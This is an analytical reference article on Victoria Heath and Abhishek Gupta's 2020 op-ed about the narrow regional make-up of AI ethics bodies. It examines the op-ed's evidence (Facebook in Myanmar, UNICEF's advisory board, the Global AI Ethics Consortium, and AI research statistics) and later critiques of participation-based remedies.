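# Victoria Heath and Abhishek Gupta's 2020 op-ed on global inclusion in AI ethics

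## AI ethics guidelines and the two authors before September 2020

*AI ethics groups are repeating one of society's classic mistakes* is an opinion article by Abhishek Gupta and Victoria Heath, researchers at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit based in Canada. MIT Technology Review published it in September 2020. Gupta and Heath argue that the people who write AI ethics guidelines come from too few parts of the world.

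AI ethics guidelines are published principles on how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Government agencies, companies and professional societies use them to commit themselves, or urge others, to make systems that are fair and transparent and do no harm. Some guidelines also include specific practices, and Gupta and Heath give the examples of routine internal audits and protections for data that could identify a user. Guidelines usually have no legal force, so a company that breaks its own principles usually faces no penalty for that alone.

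Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, collected 84 AI ethics guidelines and found that 88% had appeared after 2016. Companies issued 19 and government agencies 18, while most of the rest came from universities, intergovernmental organisations, non-profits and professional societies. Google published its principles in 2018, during what Public Seminar (2024) describes as an employee protest over the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Such timing fed a suspicion, which Jobin and colleagues also record, that companies were publishing principles to avoid regulation.

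An AI ethics body, meaning an advisory board, expert panel, council or consortium, wrote or advised on many of these texts. The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group, which produced the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, convened an expert group on AI in society. Singapore set up an advisory council, and a select committee of the House of Lords did similar work in Britain. The sponsor typically chooses the members and sets the task. Members who write the guideline themselves decide much of what matters in it, such as which harms it lists, how it defines a word like "fairness" and whom it holds responsible. Other bodies only comment on a draft that someone else has written.

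### The 2019 count

No database of guidelines existed, so Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, who worked at ETH Zurich, built their own search. They began with four web pages that collected links to AI principles, where they found 27 eligible documents. Six Google keyword searches, each checked to the 200th result, added 28. Checking the references in these documents added 17, and monitoring new publications until 23 April 2019 added the last 12. To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI in its title or description, take a moral position on what should be done, and be written in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

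One researcher then read all 84 documents and tagged every relevant passage, which produced 3,457 tags, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers sorted the tags into categories and identified eleven principles. No principle appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (the avoidance of harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

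The guidelines used the same words but agreed much less on what they meant. Companies tended to write about benefits to their customers, while many other documents promised benefits to "everyone" or to humanity, and one to all sentient creatures. On transparency, data protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. The kind of organisation that writes a guideline therefore seems to affect what its principles mean. Jobin and colleagues did not examine whether the drafters' region has a similar effect, and they could hardly have done so with so few guidelines from outside the rich countries.

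Jobin and colleagues counted 20 documents from the United States, 19 from the European Union, 14 from the United Kingdom and 4 from Japan. (The EU figure would be 33 with Britain, which was still a member at the time.) Australia, Canada, Iceland, India, Norway, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had one each, and most of the remainder came from international organisations and alliances. India's paper, from the government think tank NITI Aayog, was the only one from a national issuer in a low- or middle-income country. The collection had no document from China or from any African or South American country. Jobin and colleagues described Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia as under-represented. They worried that richer countries were shaping the debate in a way that could neglect local knowledge and cultural pluralism.

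Some of that gap may come from the search, which used English keywords and excluded guidelines available only in Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese or Arabic. Jobin and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias towards English. These language limits probably do not explain why the search found no African guidelines, though, since many African governments publish in English or French, and both were eligible.

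The count has a second limit, which matters more for an argument about who sits on panels. It records where the issuing organisation is based, not where the drafters come from. An expert group in Paris can have Kenyan members, for example, so the figures are at best indirect evidence about membership. They also describe the field only as it stood in 2019, when most of the documents were less than three years old.

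Writers usually describe the imbalance as one between the Global North and the Global South. "Global South" loosely refers to mostly low- and middle-income countries, many of them former colonies, and "Global North" to wealthier countries, mainly in North America and Europe. The division is only roughly geographical (Australia normally counts as North), and the terms are contested.

### Gupta and Heath

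Abhishek Gupta (1992–2024) was a machine-learning engineer at Microsoft, where he also sat on an internal responsible-AI board. He and Renjie Butalid founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in 2018. According to its *About* page, the institute aims to give citizens, policymakers and business leaders enough knowledge of AI's effects on society to help shape them. In a Meetup listing titled *AI Ethics*, Gupta is named as the host of a working session on the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of principles that a forum in the city announced in November 2017.

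Heath came to AI ethics from policy research and communications. She grew up in Saudi Arabia and earned a master's degree in global affairs at the University of Toronto. According to GISWatch's profile *Victoria Heath*, her research focused on technology, gender and security in the Gulf. She studied the campaigns for women's right to drive in Saudi Arabia and whether the United Arab Emirates' national AI strategy took gender into account. This gave her some experience reading AI policy from outside Europe and North America, which few people in the field had in 2020.

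Heath was communications manager at Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of open copyright licences. She was also a volunteer researcher at the institute, according to Creative Commons' page *Victoria Heath*. By March 2021 she was the institute's associate director of governance and strategy, the title given in *The Abuse and Misogynoir Playbook, explained* (2021), the institute's transcript of a panel she moderated. Before the op-ed, she and Gupta had co-written *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, the institute's survey of research and news, with seven others.

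Both had ties to the field they went on to criticise. Gupta's employer had issued two of the 84 documents in the Zurich collection. The collection also includes the Montreal Declaration and a set of tenets from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that several large technology companies founded in 2016. The institute worked with the Partnership in the spring of 2020.

### The meetups, and one consultation in detail

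The institute worked mainly through open meetups, which took place in person before the pandemic. McGill University's *Discussion with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute* (2019) describes the format of one in November 2019: the organisers circulated readings a week ahead, and participants split into small groups, which then reported back to the whole room. In 2020 the meetups moved online, and the institute used many of them to prepare answers to official consultations. The institute's *Public Consultations* page gives dates for six sessions between 4 May and 5 July of that year, on Scotland's AI strategy, a European Commission white paper, intellectual property and the publication of AI research.

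For example, the institute and the Partnership on AI held sessions on 13 and 20 May about publication norms, the customs and rules that govern whether, when and how researchers release their work. The worry is that publishing some AI research can do harm. The institute cites the case of a paper that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Other researchers pressed its publisher, Springer, to withdraw it.

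Gupta and Heath describe the meetups as open to anybody with an internet connection or a phone, though people had to register and the hosting software limited the number of places. The institute advertised the sessions in its newsletter, beginning with *AI Ethics #8*. *AI Ethics #9* explained that the second session would build on the first, but that newcomers were welcome and would receive notes from the earlier discussion. It also moved the second session to 11:45 a.m. and extended it from an hour to an hour and a half. If the listing is in Montreal time, the session was scheduled to start at 9:15 p.m. in Mumbai and 11:45 p.m. in Macau. Gupta and Heath mention meeting a student in Mumbai and a professor living in Macau through the meetups.

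The Partnership on AI supplied the general question for both sessions, which was how researchers should publish new work so that it does the most good and the least harm. The goal was a set of recommendations for publishers. Staff at the institute wrote these up in *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), which appeared on 18 September 2020 with Gupta, Heath and their colleague Camylle Lanteigne as its contacts. The title page puts the staff first, describing the contents as staff insights and analysis "supplemented by workshop contributions". The report does not identify whether a participant or an employee proposed any of its six recommendations, so a reader cannot trace a comment from the meetup to the page or see which comments the staff left out.

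Some of the recommendations are modest. Journals should allow extra pages for negative results, researchers should publish what they expect to find before they start, and other venues should require a statement of each paper's broader impact, as NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had begun to do. The institute also wanted better tools for deciding what to publish, such as outside expert panels.

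The most detailed proposal concerns peer review. A journal would start with a list of risks that an AI model might pose, each weighted by severity. Every reviewer would score the relevant risks from 0 to 5 for likelihood, multiply each score by the risk's weight, and add up the results. The average of the reviewers' totals would be the paper's score. A paper that scored above a set limit could face rejection, further discussion by outside experts, or stricter conditions for publication.

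The institute's report leaves open who chooses the list and the weights, though a good deal depends on that choice. It does cover the choice of reviewers, where the op-ed's argument already appears. The institute's staff argue that reviewers should differ in race, gender, disability, class and geography, because a group with similar backgrounds will overlook harms to people outside it. They also recommend a network of peers to assess risky models, borrowing the "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they would have in it. Reviewers would consider a model from the position of various invented people. The staff add that imagining other people does not replace bringing them into the field.

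They also saw that their own proposals could shut people out. Stricter norms might most burden new researchers in countries where AI research is just beginning, some of whom would not know the norms. A committee with the power to call research too dangerous could use that power against marginalised researchers. They suggested a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each rejection, and a right of appeal to a second committee.

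It is hard to tell whether any of this changed what publishers did. In May 2021, the Partnership on AI published its own six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. One overlaps with what came out of the meetups. It called on conferences and journals to widen peer review to cover a paper's later consequences, and to set up a separate review process based on risk. The overlap is weak evidence that the May 2020 participants had any effect, because the idea was circulating well before the meetups, as the NeurIPS requirement shows.

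There is little public record of who those people were. The institute reported in its newsletters after both the first and second sessions that participants had joined from "many countries", but the report has no attendance figure or list of countries. Those details could have been recorded. That same summer, two other Montreal groups, Mila and Algora Lab (where Lanteigne also worked), ran about 50 discussions for UNESCO's consultation on AI ethics, and the Montréal Declaration's *UNESCO's Open Dialogue On AI* gives the turnout as 611 people from 54 countries. There is good documentation that the invitation to the publication sessions was open, but not of how far around the world it reached.

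## The argument of the op-ed and its evidence

*AI ethics groups are repeating one of society's classic mistakes*, published by MIT Technology Review on 14 September 2020, starts from the premise that words like "fairness", "privacy" and "bias" mean different things in different places. What people expect of these ideas depends on their political, social and economic circumstances, and the risks of AI also vary by place. Yet the bodies writing global guidelines draw on only a few regions, so Gupta and Heath expect the results to reflect the outlook of North America and northwestern Europe in particular. They argue that such standards would at best be "meaningless and ineffective" everywhere, and at worst lead to more AI systems that entrench existing biases and ignore local cultures.

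The op-ed's title refers to a mistake that predates AI. Gupta and Heath write that new technology has often benefited the West while worsening inequality, political oppression and environmental destruction elsewhere. They think AI ethics could repeat this, and that including non-Western countries is the "best way" to prevent it.

Heath and Gupta concede that the existing groups are well-intentioned and do worthwhile work, and they want the AI community to agree on international definitions of ethical AI. So they support writing global guidelines but object to who is writing them. They don't explain how shared definitions would fit with meanings that differ by place.

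The argument depends on narrow membership making a guideline worse and on the worse guideline doing harm. The best evidence would be a case where a narrow panel missed something that a broader one would have caught, and people were harmed as a result. Gupta and Heath give no such case. They offer two examples of narrow membership, some statistics about research, and one example of harm, which did not involve an ethics panel.

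### Facebook in Myanmar

Gupta and Heath write that in 2018 Facebook was slow to act on misinformation in Myanmar that "ultimately led to human rights abuses". They add that a Facebook-funded assessment attributed this partly to the company's community guidelines and moderation policies, which did not address the country's political and social realities.

The assessment is BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). BSR, a non-profit that specialises in business and human rights, carried it out between May and September that year. Its staff visited Myanmar twice, consulted about 60 stakeholders, and interviewed Facebook employees. Facebook could comment, but BSR kept editorial control. Myanmar then had around 20 million Facebook users, about as many as it had internet users, and Facebook had no staff in the country.

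The op-ed's summary of the findings is about half right. BSR observed that Facebook's Community Standards, its rules on what people may post, relied on assumptions such as free speech and the rule of law that did not hold in Myanmar. However, the local people BSR consulted mostly considered the rules "largely fit for purpose" and complained that Facebook did not enforce them. BSR's main remedy was therefore more Burmese staff who understood the country. In August 2018, Facebook reported that 60 Myanmar-language experts were reviewing posts, and it expected to have at least 100 by the end of the year.

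The date is also misleading. Civil society organisations had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012, according to BSR. Writing for the company in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (2018), Warofka accepted that Facebook had not been "doing enough" before that year. This is awkward for an argument about inclusion, because people in Myanmar had been telling Facebook about the problem for six years without getting a response.

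"Led to" is also stronger than the source supports. BSR wrote that the relationship between posts and offline harm was not fully understood, and that Facebook's link to human rights violations "should not be overestimated". Facebook paid for the report, which is a reason for some caution about that judgment. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the report "anodyne" and disputed news coverage that had treated it as an admission of guilt. It seems fair to say that people used Facebook to spread hatred and incite violence, and that the company's slowness made this easier. How much violence would have happened anyway is unclear.

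A larger problem is that the Myanmar case is about a company's content moderation. The Community Standards are rules for users, and no advisory panel wrote them, whereas AI ethics guidelines are advice to people who build or regulate AI. The analogy still has some force, since in both cases people in one place write rules for the whole world. But the failure in Myanmar came largely after the rules were written, and a more diverse drafting group would not obviously have prevented it.

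BSR's report contains good evidence for the op-ed's first premise, for which Gupta and Heath give no example. Most of the local people BSR consulted worried more about violence than about Facebook removing too much speech. One said they were less concerned about free expression than many in the "international community" because they lived so much closer to the harm. A panel in California could easily have had the opposite priority. Local people also had different habits on Facebook. Young adults often shared passwords, and people usually passed on a post by copying its text instead of using the "share" button. Interviewees suggested searching for copied text, a useful idea that an outsider might not have had, though Facebook seemed to know of most such suggestions already.

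### The two ethics bodies

As evidence, Gupta and Heath cite the expert advisory group for AI for Children, a project of UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. They state that none of the group's members came from the parts of the world where young people are most concentrated, such as Africa, Asia and the Middle East.

UNICEF published its draft guidance on 16 September 2020, two days after the op-ed, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Draft Policy Guidance on AI for Children* (2020). The acknowledgements in UNICEF's *Policy guidance on AI for children* (2020) list eleven members of the advisory board. Three worked for the World Economic Forum, three for the standards arm of IEEE (an engineers' association) and two for the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard. The other three came from the British children's charity 5Rights, the British branch of the consultancy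 PwC, and UNICEF Finland. The list doesn't give nationalities, but judging by the members' employers, the op-ed is correct.

The op-ed leaves out the rest of the process. The board gave "overall project support and inputs", while four other people wrote the text, two from UNICEF and two from European organisations. Before that, UNICEF held five regional workshops for experts, with more than 200 participants from 39 countries. A survey of people who could not attend received 33 responses, including some from Cameroon, Jamaica and Nepal. UNICEF also consulted almost 250 children in Brazil, Chile, South Africa, Sweden and the United States.

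Much of this was public before September. UNICEF's *How can we build AI that empowers children in Africa?* (2020), published in March, collects reflections from a February workshop in Cape Town. UNICEF's *#ai4children workshop recap* describes a two-hour online session in June with experts from six countries, including China, Malaysia and the Philippines. Gupta and Heath write that many international organisations seem "not to be trying very hard" to involve people from under-represented regions. That judgement is harsh given this example. Still, UNICEF lists no expert workshop for the Middle East or South Asia, and a two-hour session is a much smaller role than a place on the board.

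UNICEF largely agreed with the op-ed's account of the problem. Its draft describes developing countries as absent or under-represented in most prominent forums on AI. UNICEF took comments on the draft until mid-October 2020 and was due to hold a Global Forum on AI for Children with the Finnish government on 30 November and 1 December 2021, according to Global Issues' *Digital Child's Play* (2021).

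The second body is the Global AI Ethics Consortium. Gupta and Heath point out that it had no founding members from institutions in the Middle East, Africa or Latin America, and call this "a stark example of colonial patterns". The factual claim is again correct. *The Global AI Ethics Consortium (GAIEC)* (2020), from the Technical University of Munich's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, names ten founders, none of whom worked in those regions. The seven people the institute lists as joining soon afterwards all came from European institutions.

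But half of the founders worked in Asia or Australia: two in Tokyo and one each in Singapore, Melbourne and Beijing. Dividing countries by income describes the group's gaps better than dividing them into the West and everyone else, since Beijing was the only one of these cities in a middle-income country and no founder worked in a low-income one. Gupta and Heath use both divisions, asking at one point for voices from "low- and middle-income countries" and at another for "non-Western countries". The consortium could have met the second request, but not the first, by adding another professor from Tokyo.

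The ethics body was also an odd choice to write global guidelines. Its founders set it up in April 2020 to support research on the ethics of using data and AI against COVID-19 and other pandemics. They may have called colleagues they already knew, which would explain the gap in membership but not excuse it. Gupta and Heath do not mention the host institute's funding. ITPro's *Facebook and TUM create joint AI ethics research centre* reported that Facebook had promised the institute $7.5 million over five years. An ethics body's sponsor could plausibly matter as much as where its members are based.

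According to the TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, the consortium had broadened after two years to 36 experts on six continents, which implies at least one member in Africa and one in South America. It is unclear whether the op-ed contributed to this. The consortium also announced a repository for civil society and held an annual meeting in May 2022 on priorities for AI ethics, but the institute's latest news item about the consortium is *The Global AI Ethics Consortium (GAIEC) discusses the role of AI Ethics* (2022), from that June.

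Two bodies are too few to show that "many" panels lack regional diversity. Jobin and colleagues' count of guidelines gives the claim broader but only indirect support.

### The figures for 2018

Gupta and Heath connect the make-up of ethics bodies to the concentration of AI research. They report that authors in East Asia, North America or Europe wrote 86% of the papers at AI conferences in 2018, and that 51% of the AI patents published that year came from North America. They also write that fewer than 10% of the references in papers from these regions are to papers "from another region".

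The first two figures match AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), an annual collection of statistics about the field. It attributes 33% of conference papers to East Asia, 27% to North America and 26% to Europe, for a total of 86%. "East Asia" here includes the Pacific, and "Europe" includes Central Asia.

The figure for references does not appear in the report's chapter on research, and whether it is correct depends on what "another region" means. Between 2014 and 2018, about 93% of citations in AI conference papers worldwide went to papers from the three regions. That leaves about 7% for everywhere else, so "fewer than 10%" is about right if it means references to papers from outside all three. But most readers would assume that a Chinese paper citing an American one is citing another region. The AI Index gives the share for each such pairing:

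| Papers from | Citing North America | Citing Europe | Citing East Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 17% | 7% | 6% |
| Europe | 10% | 13% | 4% |
| East Asia | 13% | 6% | 11% |

The percentages are shares of all AI conference citations in the world. The six pairings in which one region cites another add up to 46%, while the three regions' citations of themselves add up to 41%. On the ordinary reading, the op-ed's figure is badly wrong, and the three regions often cited each other's work. The more accurate version would have supported Gupta and Heath's argument just as well, since it shows how rarely anybody cited research from the rest of the world.

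Heath and Gupta also omitted a stronger statistic from the same chapter, that applicants filed over 94% of AI patents in high-income countries. But India published the third-largest number of AI conference papers between 2015 and 2018, behind the United States and China. The research gap therefore mainly affected Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, and less clearly the Global South as a whole.

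Research figures may be a poor guide to the makeup of ethics bodies. If panels mirrored research, East Asia would have had about a third of the seats on UNICEF's board, but it had none. The consortium's founders come closer to mirroring research. East Asia also had a much smaller part in writing guidelines than in research, at least in the 2019 count, which covered a limited range of languages.

The research figures have since moved further from Western dominance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, published in April 2026, reports that China now leads in publications, citations and patents granted. The Next Web (2026) gives China's share of AI patents as 69.7%. Some of the change since 2018 may come from differences in how the two editions count patents, but patents no longer illustrate North American dominance. The United States still leads in building AI systems, with 50 of the models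 that Stanford HAI treats as notable in 2025, compared with 30 for China and 5 for South Korea.

Africa's position looks much worse. iAfrica reports from the same edition that Sub-Saharan Africa produced 0.83% of AI publications between 2013 and 2024, while the Middle East and North Africa together produced 4.27%. East Asia and the Pacific produced 26.42% in 2024.

### What Gupta and Heath recommend

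The op-ed makes four direct requests:

- Companies that write AI ethics guidelines should engage users from around the world to help create the standards.
- The same companies should know how their policies apply in different contexts.
- People working in AI ethics should prioritise voices from low- and middle-income countries, especially in the Global South, and from historically marginalised communities. Gupta and Heath add that there are many experts from under-represented regions whom advisory groups could include.
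- Anyone who wants ethical AI must first build trust with people whom AI systems have harmed, beginning with "meaningful engagement". The alternative, they warn, is "ethics washing", which means using talk of ethics to improve an organisation's image without changing what it does.

Heath and Gupta then praise three existing efforts: their own institute's open meetups, the Partnership on AI's visa proposals, and Masakhane, an African research group.

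The visa proposals respond to a real obstacle, since researchers cannot speak at a conference in a country they cannot enter. In *Visa Laws, Policies and Practices* (2019), the Partnership on AI made nine policy recommendations. It asked governments to review applications faster. It also asked them to lift caps on visas for people with technical skills and create separate visa categories for AI experts (Fortune, 2019). It advised conference organisers to contact officials in the host country well in advance, describe the event and tell them how many people were invited. The Partnership expected political resistance because many governments were tightening immigration.

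These changes would mostly help people who already have specialist skills, and would do little for, say, a farmer whom an automated system has refused a loan. Some of the specialists might also move permanently to a richer country, leaving fewer experts at home. However, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI.

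Masakhane (the op-ed spells it "Maskhane") brings together African researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, to work on machine translation for languages the field has neglected. This may be the recommendation most relevant to Myanmar, though it has no direct connection to who sits on an ethics panel. Some of the people BSR consulted doubted that automated moderation could handle Burmese, because there was so little translated text to train it on. Facebook's tools did improve. The company said that it found 52% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the second quarter of 2018 before anyone reported it, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017.

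Gupta and Heath do not compare inclusion with any other remedy, so their claim that it is the "best way" is only an assertion. BSR's many recommendations for Myanmar included drawing on local people's knowledge, but also a company-wide human rights policy, regular reports on enforcement in Myanmar, research into how hate speech spreads, and support for legal reform. For AI more generally, other remedies could include binding laws in the countries concerned or money for their regulators. Some of these measures might do more than changing who sits on a panel, though others might depend on that change.

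The recommendations also lack the details that an organisation would need to act on them, such as how many seats each region should get and whether new members should have a vote or only a chance to comment. It is hard to tell from the op-ed's standard whether UNICEF's workshops counted as meaningful engagement, or whether the consortium had done enough once it reached six continents. A short opinion piece cannot settle everything, but organisations are most likely to disagree on these points.

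The op-ed also doesn't address funding, selection or language, and the Myanmar assessment shows why they matter. Local groups told BSR that they wanted to work with Facebook but lacked the resources to do its moderation. Others urged the company to look beyond the "usual suspects" and meet poor and rural people outside Yangon and Mandalay, the two largest cities. One interviewee wanted material to counter hate speech in Ta'ang, Shan, Karen and Mon as well as Burmese. A panel with one seat for Myanmar would still have to decide which of these people should fill it and which language they could use.

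## Objections from 2020 to 2025: whether inclusion brings influence

The op-ed seems to have attracted little direct comment. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarised it in a short news notice without taking a view. Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, agreed with it in a paragraph on his website. He added that places on AI ethics bodies tend to go with funding, and that nobody sets money aside to widen participation.

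Other researchers have examined the same idea much more thoroughly, though not in reply to the op-ed. Their criticisms still apply to it because they concern any plan to improve AI ethics by changing who takes part.

Few of these objections dispute the op-ed's diagnosis; they mostly dispute its remedy. Roche, Wall and Lewis (2022), in *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives*, searched 463 AI policy documents for terms relating to the Global South and other under-represented groups, and concluded that voices from the South were largely absent. They don't cite Gupta and Heath. A keyword search doesn't show who wrote a document, so this is again indirect evidence about membership. But the sample is more than five times the size of the 2019 count, and it supports the same conclusion.

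### Participation without power

In July 2020, two months before the op-ed, Sloane, Moss, Awomolo and colleagues warned of "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They meant using people's participation to make a project look legitimate, regardless of how much influence those people had. The paper sorts participation into work, consultation and justice. Someone who labels training data, for example, helps build an AI system but may get little in return and have no say over its purpose. Sloane and colleagues want designers to recognise such participation as work, fit consultations to their context, and make participation genuine and long-term if they present it as a form of justice. They also propose a database of cases where participation failed.

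Gupta and Heath had offered meaningful engagement as the alternative to ethics washing, but engagement can itself be a form of ethics washing. Bondre, writing for the same Munich institute that hosts the consortium Gupta and Heath criticised, says this commonly happens when organisers ask a community for its views only after they have defined the problem and chosen the technical approach. Participants can then comment on the options but can't add one. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) records a related worry, that companies co-opt participatory work for their own ends.

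The timing of a consultation is therefore worth checking. UNICEF's regional workshops do fairly well by this measure, since they took place before the draft guidance appeared. But early consultation isn't enough, because organisers can still ignore what they hear.

Chan, Okolo, Terner and colleagues (2021) go further in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*, arguing that institutions should focus more on redistributing power, "rather than just on including underrepresented groups". They also do not cite the op-ed, and their main concern is who builds AI and profits from it, whereas Gupta and Heath's was who writes guidelines.

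Chan and colleagues first cite data labelling, the repetitive work of tagging images, text or video so that a model can learn from them. This work already includes many people in poorer countries. Workers at Samasource, a labelling company, earned around $8 a day, while the company made $19 million in 2019. The comparison is rough because Chan and colleagues do not say how many workers shared the income, and they accept that $8 may be a living wage in some places. They argue more persuasively that labelling does not lead to better jobs. Workers often do not know what their labels are for, learn few technical skills, and rarely get to know the client, who might otherwise have hired or trained them.

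Chan and colleagues also cite a median wage of about $2 an hour on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They concede that their wage statistics come from the United States, and they assume that conditions elsewhere are similar or worse. They put the Global South's share of Mechanical Turk workers at under 2%, but also report that the vast majority of workers are in the United States and India. Both can be true only if India is not counted as part of the Global South.

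The evidence on company laboratories is better. A 2020 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Chan and colleagues cite, covered 62 AI laboratories at Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Of these, 68% were outside the United States, including only four in Africa, but 68% of the staff worked in the United States. If both figures cover the same laboratories, the average American one had about four and a half times as many staff as the average foreign one. Chan and colleagues understate this gap when they say the foreign offices had half as many staff on average.

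A laboratory in Africa does not necessarily have local leadership. The head of Google's Accra laboratory was originally from Senegal but was recruited from Facebook's offices in California. The head of Microsoft's Nairobi laboratory came from its research arm in India. A company can truthfully report that it does AI research on several continents while most of its researchers work in one country and most of its important decisions are probably made there.

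As a remedy, Chan and colleagues propose that poorer countries develop their own AI industries through import substitution, a policy of replacing foreign goods with domestic ones until local firms can compete abroad. They credit this policy with part of South Korea's growth. For AI, a government would invest in education and infrastructure, fund domestic developers, and limit how much foreign companies could participate in the local market or profit from it. They want this investment to go into research and building models rather than more labelling.

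It is unclear how many countries could do this. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that import substitution needs a capable state and skilled workers, and that countries without them can end up with less industry than they started with. Gwagwa and Mollema argue in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) that a few companies dominate the world market so heavily that developing rival models is too expensive for most people in the South. The proposal looks more realistic for India or Brazil than for Malawi.

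In February 2021, five months after the op-ed, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a sympathetic summary of this argument by Royer (2021), *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development (Research Summary)*. Royer, who managed the institute's educational programme, ends by agreeing that true inclusion is impossible without a redistribution of power. The summary suggests that people at the institute saw the argument as building on their own, though one employee's summary is not an official position.

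Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, brings the criticism back to governance with the term "paradox of participation", borrowed from development studies. An organisation can include people from every region in fair proportion while the harm to those regions continues, because the same people still control the money, the agenda and the decisions. Png quotes a 1999 article by Frances Cleaver, who found little evidence that participation improved the lives of the most vulnerable people in the long term. Cleaver was writing about development projects, so her finding is a reason for caution about AI panels, not direct evidence that they fail.

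Png proposes three roles for people and governments in the Global South:

- **Challenging governance that excludes them.** In Kenya, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission took legal action against the government's national identity system, arguing that it violated constitutional rights to privacy and equality.
- **Interpreting harms.** An outsider might see South Africa's Smart ID as an ordinary identity card. It reminds some citizens of the population register that the apartheid government used to segregate them by race.
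- **Supplying other ways to govern.** Png's examples include coalitions such as the Group of 77, through which poorer countries negotiate together at the United Nations.

An advisory panel mostly allows only the second role. A member can explain what an identity card means in Johannesburg, but is unlikely to sue the sponsor. Png also thinks that if people from the South helped to set the agenda, it would focus more on mining, labelling work and the ownership of data centres. She observes that global AI initiatives often expect civil society groups to advise them without pay. She recommends paying the groups, which would partly address Downes's complaint.

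Gupta and Heath have a reasonable reply to much of this. In *AI ethics groups are repeating one of society's classic mistakes*, they asked for "meaningful engagement" and wanted to hear from people who did not already hold power, and they never claimed that a seat was enough. Png herself calls inclusion the first step away from exclusion, and Chan and colleagues want local people in management and in the drafting of ethics declarations. A seat can also lead to power, since a member sees drafts early, meets officials and can object on the record. It is also much quicker to arrange, since UNICEF could have added three people to its board within weeks, while a national AI industry takes decades to build.

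The reply is weak because all the op-ed's evidence about ethics bodies concerns who their members were. Someone who took its complaints at face value could fix them by changing the membership. An organisation might then find it easier to resist further demands because its membership looked right. None of these works measures how often that happens, or how often membership leads to influence. On balance, the objection seems to show that the op-ed's remedy is incomplete rather than mistaken.

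### What regional labels hide

The Kenyan case raises a different problem. The government and the groups that took it to court were both Kenyan, so either could have filled a Kenyan seat on a panel about identity systems. The panel would have looked equally diverse with either, but the choice between them might have reversed its advice.

Heath knew of this problem by the end of 2020. That December she summarised a chapter by the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun in *AI and the Global South* (2020). Arun argues that there are "countless Souths", including refugees in Europe and poor people in countries with rich elites. Her four examples of exploitation are Facebook in Myanmar; Aadhaar, India's biometric identity database, which Indian elites promoted and which has shut some people out of welfare; the collection of biometric data from refugees in Europe by governments and aid agencies; and China's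 sale of surveillance technology to governments such as those of Ethiopia and Zimbabwe.

Only the Myanmar case fits the op-ed's picture of Western technology doing harm elsewhere. An Indian software billionaire helped to fund and create Aadhaar. He would have been a natural choice for an Indian seat on a global panel, but the panel would probably not have chosen people who had lost their welfare payments.

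For *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?* (2025), Radiya-Dixit and Christin contacted 60 scholars and practitioners in AI ethics and interviewed 20 of them, for 30 to 60 minutes each, about how they understood and used the term "Global South". The interviewees worked in countries including Brazil, Ghana, India, Namibia and the United States. All spoke English, and 15 had doctorates. Radiya-Dixit and Christin acknowledge these biases in the sample, and that few interviewees came from government or business.

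The interviewees said the term misleads in four ways. It groups very different countries together as if they were alike. It suggests that they are behind in developing and regulating AI, and that their people do not understand technology. It also presents them as a market for richer countries' products, with influence running in only one direction.

A South African researcher pointed out that China claims to belong to the Global South while having far more power than South Africa, including over the internet cables that serve Africa. A Black Brazilian interviewee thought Black Brazilians' experiences were often closer to those of lower castes in India than to those of white elites in São Paulo. Hakim (a pseudonym), an Ethiopian working in Europe, recalled a panel where the facilitator kept asking about AI regulation "in Africa", which has over 50 countries and no common regulation.

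Despite these complaints, 18 of the 20 had used the term in their own public writing. Several felt they had to. A researcher in Latin America said that reviewers expected her to justify a study of her own country by its relevance to the Global South, while American researchers rarely had to explain why they studied the United States. The figure of 18 probably overstates how common the term is in AI ethics, since Radiya-Dixit and Christin found interviewees partly by searching for people who used it or similar words.

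Hakim's other remark is more damaging to the op-ed. Hakim said that even when people from the Global South are included, it is "more as a token", or to talk about the South, and not for their expertise. Such tokenism is likely when a panel recruits someone to represent a missing region. Even if the new member has spent a career on machine translation, the others will turn to them when Africa comes up.

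Radiya-Dixit and Christin suggest naming the particular country or community rather than replacing "Global South" with another label. "Majority World", which some interviewees preferred, also groups together very different countries, and the two researchers expect any replacement to acquire the same stereotypes in time. They recommend specific frameworks, such as theories about caste or Indigenous rights, for connecting the experiences of several communities. In a policy brief, *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* (2025), they also propose public investment in research led by local universities and community organisations, so that this research depends less on American technology companies and foreign aid. A South African academic had told them how hard it was to refuse a large funder's suggestions without other sources of money.

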